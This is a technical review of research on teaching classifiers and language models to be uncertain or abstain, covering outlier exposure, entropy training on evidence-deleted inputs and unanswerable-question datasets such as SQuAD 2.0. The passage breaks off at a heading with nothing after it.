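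*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that calibration gets worse after instruction-tuning in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the instruction data, and also tries label smoothing as a remedy. But Huang and colleagues tested models on questions that have a correct option, so better calibration there doesn't show that a model would become less confident if someone removed a fact needed to answer.

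Other methods soften the training signal selectively. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) criticizes the plain entropy term as "blind" because it raises entropy across all tokens alike, and proposes a method that raises it mainly where the model was already uncertain.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) selects whole training examples instead. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on questions it could already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar material, the two rose together. The method applies smoothing or the confidence penalty only to examples on which the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this cut calibration error by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.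 However, the method selects examples based on what the model knows, not on whether the question is complete. It also adds doubt to examples that the model already answers well.

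## What does training on unrelated inputs (outlier exposure) teach?

Outlier exposure adds inputs from outside a classifier's task to its ordinary labelled examples, and trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on the added inputs. For example, the training data for a classifier of cats and trucks might also include photos of waterfalls and guitars. Unlike label smoothing, the method trains the classifier to be uncertain only on the added inputs.

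Outlier exposure addresses classifiers' well-known tendency to be confident about inputs that belong to none of their classes. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits often have 91% confidence in an answer when the input is random noise. If training lowers confidence on such inputs, a system can flag anything below a confidence threshold as an outlier.

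### From generated outliers to real ones

Lee and colleagues trained on the loss

−log q(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ q(· | x′))

where x is an ordinary example with class y, x′ is an outlier, q is the model's output, U is the uniform distribution and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero only when the output on the outlier is completely flat.

Nobody can sample everything that lies outside a task, so the choice of outliers matters. In a small experiment with two clusters of points on a plane, Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a square 100 units wide, and the classifier stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. With 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters themselves. They concluded that outliers near the edge of the training data are the most useful, and built a generator to produce them. Each round of training has three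 steps:

1. A discriminator learns to tell real training images from generated ones.
2. The generator adjusts its images to fool the discriminator and to make the classifier's output on them flatter.
3. The classifier learns to label the real images and to give a flat output on the generated ones.

Fooling the discriminator keeps the generated images close to the training data, and flattening the classifier's output moves them away from clear examples of each class, so they should end up near the edge of the training data. Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of indoor and outdoor scenes, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. The share of scenes rejected rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a classifier of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of house-number digits.

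Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name and replaced the generator with large collections of real data. Their loss for classifiers is

−log q(y | x) + λ · H(U, q(· | x′))

where H(U, q) = −(1/K) Σ log qₖ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution over K classes and the output. This equals the KL divergence plus the constant log K, so the two losses train a model in exactly the same way if λ equals β. Only the outliers differ.

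They first trained an ordinary classifier and then fine-tuned a copy on normal examples and outliers together, usually for ten passes through the data for images and two for text. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, so that accuracy on the original task hardly changed. The training outliers were web photos for the image classifiers and Wikipedia sentences for the text classifiers, while the test outliers came from other datasets. The table shows how many normal inputs the system wrongly flagged when its threshold caught 95% of the outliers (90% for text).

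| Task | Ordinary training | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Types of question | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The improvement carried over to outliers very different from those in training. The digit classifier had seen only natural photos as outliers, but it also became better at detecting emojis. Real outliers also worked better than generated ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the generator wrongly flagged 37.3% of normal images, and fine-tuning that network on real outliers cut this to 11.8%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the generator method, because Lee and colleagues had tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier and Hendrycks and colleagues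 did not.

### What the loss rewards

Let p_in(x) be the probability of the input x among normal inputs, p_out(x) its probability among the training outliers, and p(k | x) the true probability of class k for normal inputs that look like x. The average loss at x is then

−Σₖ [p_in(x) · p(k | x) + λ · p_out(x)/K] · log qₖ

Each bracket is the weight that the training data give to one class. A sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities qₖ are proportional to the weights, for the same reason that a perfectly fitted model reproduces the average smoothed label. The weights add up to p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x), so the best output is

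qₖ = [p_in(x) · p(k | x) + λ · p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove an equivalent result.

Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.5, and the top class has a true probability of 0.9. If x is equally likely among normal inputs and outliers, the model should give that class a probability of (0.9 + 0.05)/1.5, or about 0.63. This rises to about 0.86 if x is ten times as likely among normal inputs, and falls to about 0.23 if x is ten times as likely among outliers.

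With outlier exposure, the output is (1 − s) · p(k | x) + s/K, where s = λ · p_out(x) / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]. This is the label smoothing formula with the fixed ε replaced by s, which increases the more the input looks like it came from the outlier set. Whether the input contains enough information to settle the answer affects only p(k | x), which ordinary training already teaches.

This applies to any method that collects its negative examples separately. Suppose that a language model learns to reply "I don't know" to a separate set of questions. Replacing the flat target with that reply, the same derivation gives

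P(abstain | x) = λ · p_out(x) / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

The model should abstain to the degree that the question looks like it came from the negative set. If the negatives are shorter, come from another website or cover other topics, the model can lower its loss by using any of those differences. If the negatives all lack a needed fact, detecting that gap would lower the loss too. But when several features each separate the two sets perfectly, the loss is the same whichever one the model uses. For an input that could not have come from either set, the formula divides zero by zero, so the model's behavior depends on which features it happened to learn.

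There is good evidence that networks learn whichever difference between normal inputs and outliers is easiest to detect. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to normal images and used the results as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they processed the outlier sentences to look more like the normal text. Without this step, they warn, the network may find "easy-to-learn cues" that reveal which set an input belongs to. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that if the two sets of images were resized with different software methods, the network could separate them perfectly by the traces of resizing and learn nothing that helps with other outliers.

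A classifier trained to reject one kind of outlier may not learn to reject others. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers, the share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. On a set of varied photos that it had not seen in training, the share fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. In a similar, later experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the classifier accepted 0.03% of house numbers as normal images, but an average of 64% of the outliers from seven other sources.

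### Unusual inputs and insufficient inputs

An outlier is unlike the training data but may still contain enough information to determine the answer, while an input that lacks that information may look ordinary.

| | Determines the answer | Doesn't determine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks like the training data** | The complete sprint problem | The sprint problem without the sprint length |
| **Looks unusual** | The complete sprint problem written in verse | A string of random letters |

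Outlier exposure trains a model to separate familiar-looking inputs (the top row) from unfamiliar ones (the bottom row). To abstain when a fact is missing, a model must instead separate complete inputs from incomplete ones (the two columns). The sprint problem without its length has the vocabulary, format and topic of ordinary homework, so a model trained on unrelated text as outliers has no reason to treat the problem as an outlier. The model may also lose confidence in the version in verse, even though the change in style is harmless. A flat output would often be the wrong target for an incomplete input, as in the disease example.

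Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell from a photo of one side of a one-euro coin which country issued it. One side has a design specific to the country, and the other is the same for all countries. Half the training photos show the shared side, labelled with each country equally often, so ordinary training teaches the classifier to give every country the same probability when it sees that side. If photos of poker chips serve as outliers, the classifier learns to do the same for those. Its confidence can then no longer be used to tell the shared side of a coin from an object that isn't a coin. This matters because turning the object over would reveal the country only if it is a coin.

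In this example, the classifier learned the correct uncertainty from insufficient inputs with real labels, and the poker chips contributed nothing to it. If the training photos had shown only the national sides, exposure to poker chips would not have taught the classifier to be uncertain about the shared side. The shared side looks much more like a national side than like a poker chip, so the classifier might well name a country with confidence.

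Tests on real images show the same mismatch. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, looked at photos containing objects from several classes, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Ordinary classifiers were rightly uncertain about them, since more than one label is correct. But a detector that relied on this uncertainty could barely tell these photos from photos of unknown classes, scoring about 0.6 where 0.5 is chance. The opposite error also occurred, because the classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about normal photos.

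Li and colleagues tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, which was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs, it also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. They count this as a failure, which it is if the goal is to detect a change of dataset. But one of the two datasets, SNLI, has the same task, with sentence pairs from a different source. Most of these unfamiliar pairs have a clear answer, so a model that abstained on them would be making false refusals.

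Outlier exposure can make a model less accurate on images that have changed in appearance but still show a class it knows. Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and tested them on such images. Accuracy was more than 10% lower with outlier exposure. Lowering the confidence threshold would not fix this, because the model's top answer was wrong more often. Accuracy on normal images also fell. Bitterwolf and colleagues, using a different network and outlier set, found almost no loss on normal images (95.1% accuracy against 95.2%), so the drop Li and colleagues saw there is probably avoidable.

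### How far the lesson carries over

Outlier exposure can work with very few outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studied a simpler task, in which a model is given one class of normal images, such as airplanes, and has to detect anything else. An ordinary two-class classifier trained on the normal images and about 256 random photos from ImageNet beat the best earlier method, which had scored 91.6% (50% is chance). With a single outlier image, chosen by an evolutionary search, the paper's best method scored 79.3%. The choice of image mattered a great deal, since the two-class classifier scored only 26.3% with the worst image the search found.

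These results are for objects that look plainly different from the normal class. Liznerski and colleagues also tested their methods on photos of manufactured parts, where the task was to spot defects such as a damaged screw. Training on random photos hardly helped, however many they used. Their methods scored 66–70%, compared with about 99% for the best specialized method. A damaged screw looks almost exactly like a good one, just as a maths problem with one number removed looks almost like a complete one, and pictures of cats and trucks don't teach a model to spot either difference.

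Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They took their training outliers from OpenImages, a varied collection of nearly nine million photos. The table shows the share of outliers each classifier accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 76% | under 1% |
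| Classrooms | 50% | 0% |
| House numbers | 48% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 60% | 54% |

CIFAR-100 has different classes from CIFAR-10 but the same format and similar subjects. For example, it has pickup trucks where CIFAR-10 has trucks. Exposure made little difference on CIFAR-100, though it almost solved the easy cases. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier set instead, the figure for CIFAR-100 fell to 26%. Both CIFAR collections came from that set, which its creators have since withdrawn because it contained offensive images. Presumably the shared origin left the network fewer differences in style to rely on, so it had to learn more about what the images showed.

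The variety of outliers also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. Its detection score was 78.5 out of 100 with 10 outlier classes and 85.1 with 30, and further classes added almost nothing. The number of images mattered less, as using only 50,000 of the 80 million tiny images made a negligible difference.

Changing the training target helps less than changing the outliers. Instead of training a classifier to give a flat output on outliers, one can add an extra class for "none of the above". Across five combinations of datasets, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that classifiers with the extra class accepted 19.3% of unseen outliers on average, compared with 19.5% for outlier exposure and 60.8% for ordinary training. Like outlier exposure, an extra class also works less well when the training outliers are unrepresentative.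 Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

The extra class does have an advantage when all the training outliers lie close to the normal data, as Lee and colleagues intended. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on two clusters of points surrounded by outliers. With the flat target, the networks were still highly confident about many points far from both clusters. In common networks, each class's score changes at a constant rate far enough out in any direction, so the fastest-growing score eventually far exceeds the others and its probability approaches 1. With an extra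 class, the outlier class had the highest score far from the data. Both targets worked when the training outliers covered the whole area.

Vernekar and colleagues also found that the generator covered only part of the edge of the training data, even after much tuning. The task was easier in Lee and colleagues' demonstration because the classifier that guided the generator had already trained on outliers from around the data.

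Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a mathematical account of the gap between training outliers and real ones. Under certain assumptions, a trained model's total expected loss on normal inputs and real outliers is, with high probability, at most the sum of three parts:

- the lowest total loss that any model of its type could reach on normal inputs and training outliers;
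- α · L · W, where α is the weight of the outlier loss, L limits how steeply that loss can change between nearby inputs, and W is the distance between the training outliers and the real ones;
- an error that shrinks as the two training sets grow.

W is the average distance the training outliers would have to move to become the real ones. More data of the same kind reduces the sampling error but leaves W unchanged. A large W removes the guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a model will fail, because the result is only an upper limit.

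The limit also suggests why missing facts are a hard case. Deleting one number from a complete problem barely changes the input by most measures, but it may change the right output from near certainty to a wide spread. A model that handled both versions correctly would have an outlier loss that changes steeply over a short distance, so L would be large and the guarantee would be weak even if W were small.

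Wang and colleagues propose training on harder versions of the outliers. For each outlier, their method searches for the small change to the model's internal representation of it that makes the model most confident, then trains the model to spread its probability evenly across the classes there too. On the CIFAR datasets, this reduced the average share of outliers accepted as normal inputs by between 2 and 13.5 percentage points compared with ordinary outlier exposure. The method teaches the model to be uncertain about inputs near the training outliers, but these may still be very different from a normal input with a fact missing.

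### Current use, including language models

Outlier exposure remains a standard method. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests it on plant diseases alongside a classifier with an extra class for outliers, and describes the extra class as demanding in practice because developers need labelled examples of the outliers they expect. Much of the recent work tries to improve the outliers. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a variant that blends normal images with outliers to fill the space between them. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses language models that can process images to propose outliers. When the models received normal images first, their suggestions stayed close to those images, which worked well for detecting similar outliers but not very different ones.

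Researchers still report the problem the derivation predicts. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that models tend to overfit the differences between datasets when the outliers come from a different dataset than the normal images. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards the types of outlier the model has seen.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the method on early language models. They trained models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and then fine-tuned them to give every possible next token the same probability on Wikipedia text. The detector flagged passages that the model predicted poorly. At a threshold that caught 90% of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 1% for a word-level model, but only from 99% to 89% for a character-level model. The flat target is useful for this kind of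 detection but, like label smoothing, it doesn't teach a model to abstain in words, since a model that gave every token the same probability would write gibberish.

More recent work on text detects unusual inputs separately from generating the reply. *AP-OOD* (2026) trains a detector for tasks such as summarization, and can use C4, a large collection of web text, as outliers. The detector learns to place normal inputs close to a reference and outliers far from it. Suitable outliers are not always available, for instance when translating from a language with few speakers. Even with plenty of outliers, a detector trained this way would mainly learn to recognize text of the wrong kind. It would probably accept a news article with its key paragraph missing, because the input is still a news article.

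## What does training on inputs with deleted evidence teach?

Developers can also make negative examples by deleting the evidence from normal inputs. These examples keep the topic, source and format of the originals, so a model can't reject them for coming from a different dataset. But deletion can leave traces, such as very short sentences, broken grammar or black rectangles, and a model may learn to respond to those rather than to the missing evidence.

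### Shrinking a question to one word

An early attempt began as a study of which words a model relies on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, developed a procedure called input reduction, which removes the words that seem to matter least. One of their examples comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. According to the passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction then shortens the question and leaves the passage alone:

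1. Score each word by how far the model's confidence in its answer falls without that word.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat with the shorter question, and stop before a deletion that would change the answer.

To save computing time, Feng and colleagues estimated all the scores at once from the gradient of the output. At each step they tried deleting several of the lowest-scoring words, to find the shortest question that still got the same answer.

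The Tesla question shrank to the single word "did". The model still answered "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose to 0.91. On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words, and questions about images in the VQA dataset shrank to 2.30. In SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.50 words.

In another example, the passage says where the Panthers and the Broncos practiced before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. Input reduction deletes the word "Broncos" first. The question could then be about either team, but the model keeps naming the Broncos' practice site. Its confidence stays near 90% until only "Where did practice Super?" is left.

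To check that the shortened inputs really lacked information, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of people and the shortened versions to another. On SQuAD, the group with the originals scored 80.58 for matching the correct answer, and the group with the shortened versions scored 31.72. On VQA, accuracy was 76% with the originals and 41% with the shortened versions.

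The result for SNLI was less clear. With the reduced sentences, people correctly identified 28% of implications, 61% of contradictions and 53% of the pairs that were neither. If people had only been guessing, these figures would add up to about 100%, whichever label they preferred. They add up to about 140%, so some of the reduced sentences still contained useful information.

### Rewarding uncertainty on the reduced inputs

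Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum covers normal inputs x with correct answers y, and the second covers reduced inputs x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output. The confidence penalty described earlier uses the same entropy term but applies it to every input.

They set λ to 0.001 for the two text tasks and 0.0001 for VQA. The entropy term probably mattered more than these numbers suggest, because each term had its own copy of Adam, a training algorithm that divides the gradient by its typical size, which largely cancels out a constant factor such as λ.

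Like the confidence penalty, the entropy term reverses the direction of the KL divergence that outlier exposure minimizes. Both methods favor a flat output, but with K possible answers and an output q, their gradients on the logit of answer k differ:

- outlier exposure: qₖ − 1/K
- entropy training: qₖ · (log qₖ + H(q))

When a model is 99% confident in one of two possible answers, outlier exposure pushes the top logit down with a gradient of 0.49, while entropy training uses a gradient of only 0.05. At 99.9% confidence, the gradients are 0.499 and 0.007, so entropy training pushes least on the most overconfident predictions.

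A flat output is also the wrong target for the question without "Broncos", because two practice sites remain possible and the other phrases in the passage are still bad answers.

### Results and the random-deletion control

Fine-tuning left accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged, and input reduction now stopped earlier.

| Task | Accuracy on normal inputs | Words left after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs |
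|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 |
| SNLI | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47 → 49 (average of the three labels) |
| VQA | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 41 → 52 |

After fine-tuning, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. A question about whom the Broncos beat in the AFC Championship game shrank to "Who the defeat the" before fine-tuning and to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game" afterwards. The longer version keeps everything needed to answer the question.

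As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on inputs cut to the same lengths as the reduced ones by deleting random words. They give no figures but report that this neither improved accuracy on normal inputs nor made the reduced inputs longer. The choice of which words to delete therefore mattered, possibly because input reduction finds the fragments on which the model is wrongly confident. Random deletion often removes a word that the model relies on, so the model may already be unsure and have little to learn.

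The control also makes it unlikely that the models had only learned to be unsure about short questions. If they had, training on the randomly shortened inputs, which were just as short, should also have made input reduction stop earlier.

Besides length, a model could learn to treat ungrammatical strings as a cue for uncertainty, since the fragments are ungrammatical and many consist of words like "did" and "the". Only the shortest version of each question became a negative. This excluded the nearly fluent question that lacked just the word "Broncos", which is much closer to what a careless user might type.

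Another weakness of the main measure is that it repeats the procedure that produced the negatives. A longer reduced question shows that the model now changes its answer sooner as input reduction deletes words, but not how the model would respond to a question that a person left incomplete.

The human scores, a more independent check, rose to 51.61 on SQuAD after fine-tuning, still far below the 80.58 that people scored on full questions. The model therefore still kept its original answer to many questions that people could no longer answer. Part of the rise may reflect the extra words. However, people also preferred the reduced SQuAD questions to randomly shortened ones of the same length more often than before (63%, up from 54%). On VQA this preference hardly changed.

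### Scrambled sentences

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) tested nine ways to corrupt text, including sorting the words alphabetically, shuffling them, and deleting the half that mattered least to the model's prediction. Crowd workers judged 94% of the sorted sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the intact ones. But when the researchers sorted the words of one sentence in each pair from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the fine-tuned language model RoBERTa gave the same label as it had for the intact pair 79% of the time. Its average confidence was about 95%.

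Label smoothing improved calibration, cutting the error from 0.11 to 0.06, but the model still kept its label for 81.9% of the inputs with rearranged words, compared with 82.4% before. This fits the earlier argument that smoothing adds no signal about which inputs lack information.

Training on the spoiled inputs worked much better. With an entropy term and a confidence threshold, the model identified 89% of them, and with an extra class for invalid inputs it identified 97%. Accuracy on normal pairs fell from 87.3% to 86.1% with the first method and to 85.4% with the second.

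However, these models had seen all nine edits in training. Gupta and colleagues also trained models with the extra class on one edit at a time. The table shows how many spoiled inputs of each type these models identified.

| Edit used in training | Sorted words | Shuffled words | Half the words dropped | Half the words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted words | 99.7% | 99.4% | 29.3% | 41.5% |
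| First sentence copied and sorted to make the second | 75.3% | 67.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Half the words replaced | 50.2% | 49.2% | 19.3% | 99.1% |
| Half the words dropped | 90.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.9% |

The model trained on sorted words apparently learned to detect broken word order, since it also identified shuffled sentences but accepted most sentences with half their words missing. The model trained on copied sentences could use an even simpler cue, because the two sentences in each negative example contained the same words. Training on sentences with dropped words gave the broadest protection, but those sentences are also ungrammatical, so this doesn't show that the model learned to detect missing information.

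Shuffling words may also fail to remove the information a model needs. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to judge the sentiment of film reviews using only shuffled sentences. It was right 92% of the time on normal reviews, compared with 94% for a model trained normally. It couldn't have learned to use word order, so the words alone must usually have been enough to predict the label. Shuffling keeps all the words, so a flat target trains the model to be uncertain about inputs it could often classify correctly.

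### Rearranged images

The same doubt applies to images. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, studied image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of small squares. They shuffled the squares, rotated each one, or covered the center of the picture with squares from its edge. People could rarely recognize the object afterwards. But when the researchers shuffled squares 32 pixels wide, a classifier still chose the right one of 1,000 classes 57.8% of the time.

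Qin and colleagues then trained classifiers to give every class equal probability on the edited images, the same target as in outlier exposure. Accuracy on those images fell almost to chance. A classifier could achieve this just by detecting the straight seams between the squares, regardless of whether an object was visible.

There is some evidence that the classifiers learned more than this. After training with rotated squares, one classifier's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 21.4% on drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, and from 50.8% to 52.4% on photos with noise, blur and similar damage. These images have no seams, so the classifier probably also learned to rely less on local texture. But the objects are present in these images, so the scores don't measure whether the classifier becomes uncertain when an object is missing.

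### Removing the evidence for one class

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, remove evidence more precisely. Their text classifier outputs class probabilities together with a mask for each class, which gives every word a value between 0 and 1 according to how strongly it supports that class. Training uses the mask to make two altered texts. One keeps the marked words, and the other fades them into padding, the filler that models use for empty positions. The loss on the second text is

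max(0, q_c − α)

where q_c is the probability of the correct class c and α is a small constant. The penalty disappears once the probability of that class is no higher than α.

The penalty changes only the masks. Brinner and Zarrieß deliberately don't train the classifier on the altered texts, because they want the masks to explain its decisions without influencing them. The model therefore learns to locate the evidence for a prediction, but not to be uncertain when that evidence is gone.

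Their results suggest that a low probability for one class is a poor sign that a model is uncertain. They deleted the highest-scoring 5% to 95% of words from film reviews. On average, the probability of the correct label fell by 0.85, to at most 0.15. Since the only labels were positive and negative, the model must have given most of the probability to the wrong one. Removing the praise from a positive review therefore tended to make the model predict "negative" rather than become unsure.

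Even if developers applied the penalty to the classifier, the classifier could satisfy it with a confident wrong answer. The classifier could also learn to react to padding in the middle of a text, where padding doesn't normally occur.

### Text lost to compression

A language model can lose evidence when a system saves memory by discarding part of the information the model has stored about a long text, a step known as KV-cache compression. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to abstain when compression removes the answer. One question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The model should answer "Mike Medavoy" if that name survives compression and abstain otherwise. Before training, it answered "Kevin Smith" when the name was missing.

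For each step of the answer, the researchers selected the short phrase it depends on. An example counted as answerable if at least 80% of every phrase survived deletion, and as unanswerable if less than 30% of any one phrase survived. They left out the cases in between. They gave the surviving text to the model as an ordinary prompt. Training on about 2,600 examples cut the number of confident wrong answers on 366 unanswerable test questions from 232 to 7.

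Much of this improvement could come from a surface cue, the amount of text the system kept. The answer was nearly always gone when the system kept little of the text and usually present when it kept 80%. A rule that abstains whenever the system keeps less than 80% of the text, without looking at its content, was right 93% of the time, compared with 86% for the better of two trained versions.

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari therefore looked separately at 48 examples in which half the text survived. The answer was present in 22 of them, so the amount of text no longer indicated whether the answer was there. The simple rule scored 54%, the untrained model 44% and the trained model 69%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the trained model had learned something about the content. In further tests with controlled deletions, they found that its decisions depended on which evidence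 was missing and not only on the length of the text.

The model also learned some habits specific to the compression method. Training on a single method raised the score by 53 percentage points in tests with that method, but by only 21 points in tests with another method, SnapKV. Training on three methods, including SnapKV, increased the gain on SnapKV to 53 points.

The labels are imperfect because they depend on whether the names remain in the text, not on whether the words connecting them do. A text that kept "Mike Medavoy" but lost the statement that he founded the company could still be labeled answerable.

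### Blank, wrong and partly covered images

The clearest case of a model learning to recognize only the signs of an edit comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model should answer only when given the right image. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, on different combinations of these images. The table shows how often each trained version answered as if the image supported the question, and how often it refused when the image was right.

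| Images used in training | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, different field | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong image | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training on black images stopped the model from giving unsupported answers about black images but barely reduced them for wrong ones. The model had learned to recognize a blank picture, but not to check whether a picture could answer the question. Training it to refuse other kinds of questions didn't help much either. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the blank and wrong images in training with unanswerable questions about the right images, the model still gave unsupported answers to 77% of the questions with a blank or wrong image.

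Training on all four kinds of image seems to teach something more general. When this training followed a first stage that taught the model to match questions with images, the rate of unsupported answers on a separate benchmark fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy stayed the same. Refusals by the model trained on all four kinds also rose from 22% to 75% as the researchers blurred the right image. This is sensible if the blur hid the answer, but a model that refused whenever an image was blurred would show the same rise.

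This training causes many false refusals, and their rate is hard to predict. Four runs of the full two-stage method, differing only in their random starting point, refused to answer between 4% and 25% of questions paired with the right image. The runs that gave the fewest unsupported answers refused the most.

Covering only the relevant part of an image is closer to deleting one number from a maths problem than swapping the whole image is, because a swap removes all the evidence at once. In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025) cover the regions that a question depends on and use reinforcement learning to reward the answer "unknown". In other copies of the image, they cover irrelevant regions and reward the correct answer, so that the model doesn't treat every covered patch as a reason to abstain. When they covered evidence that people had marked by hand, the trained model abstained 64%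 of the time, compared with 46% for the better of two earlier methods.

This control clearly improves on masking the evidence alone, but Xu and colleagues never test the method without it, so its contribution is unknown. The covered area may also differ between the two kinds of image, which would give the model another cue. When the evidence is covered, the reward penalizes a correct answer more heavily than a wrong one. This discourages lucky guesses, but it could also teach the model to withhold an answer it can properly infer from the rest of the image.

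*Evidence-RL* (2026) addresses the difference in size by comparing the effect of removing the evidence with that of removing other regions of equal area. However, it uses the comparison to reward answers that depend on the evidence, not to train abstention. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also aims to make models use the image. It blacks out the most important patches, collects the wrong answers the model then gives, and penalizes those answers when the full image is visible. It does not train the model how to respond to the covered image.

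Black patches are also unlike most gaps in real photos, so a model that had learned to look for patches would miss those gaps. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trains models on questions labelled with the reason the evidence is missing. Among 926 unanswerable questions, the relevant detail was too small or too low in resolution in 52%, hidden or not visible in 44%, and outside the frame in 11%, with some questions counted more than once.

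## What do models learn from unanswerable questions?

People can also write insufficient inputs from scratch. These questions have normal grammar and no black patches, so a model can't recognize them by signs of editing. The best-known collection is SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD questions about Wikipedia passages. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write them. In one example, the passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the passage never gives.

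Each question had to be about the passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer, in this case the Bald Eagle Protection Act. Without these two rules, a model could have recognized many unanswerable questions because they shared few words with the passage or asked for a date when it had none. The crowdworkers also saw real SQuAD questions about the same passage, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

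A strong system of the time had an F1 score of 85.8 on the original SQuAD but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining gets full marks and any answer gets zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the plausible answers that the crowdworkers had in mind.

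Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier. On the development set, the same system scored 67.6 with the crowdworkers' questions, 83.0 with ordinary questions moved to another paragraph of the same article, and 89.6 with questions in which a program had swapped names and numbers or inserted antonyms. In each case, Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained the system on questions of the same type.

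### Learning to output "no answer"

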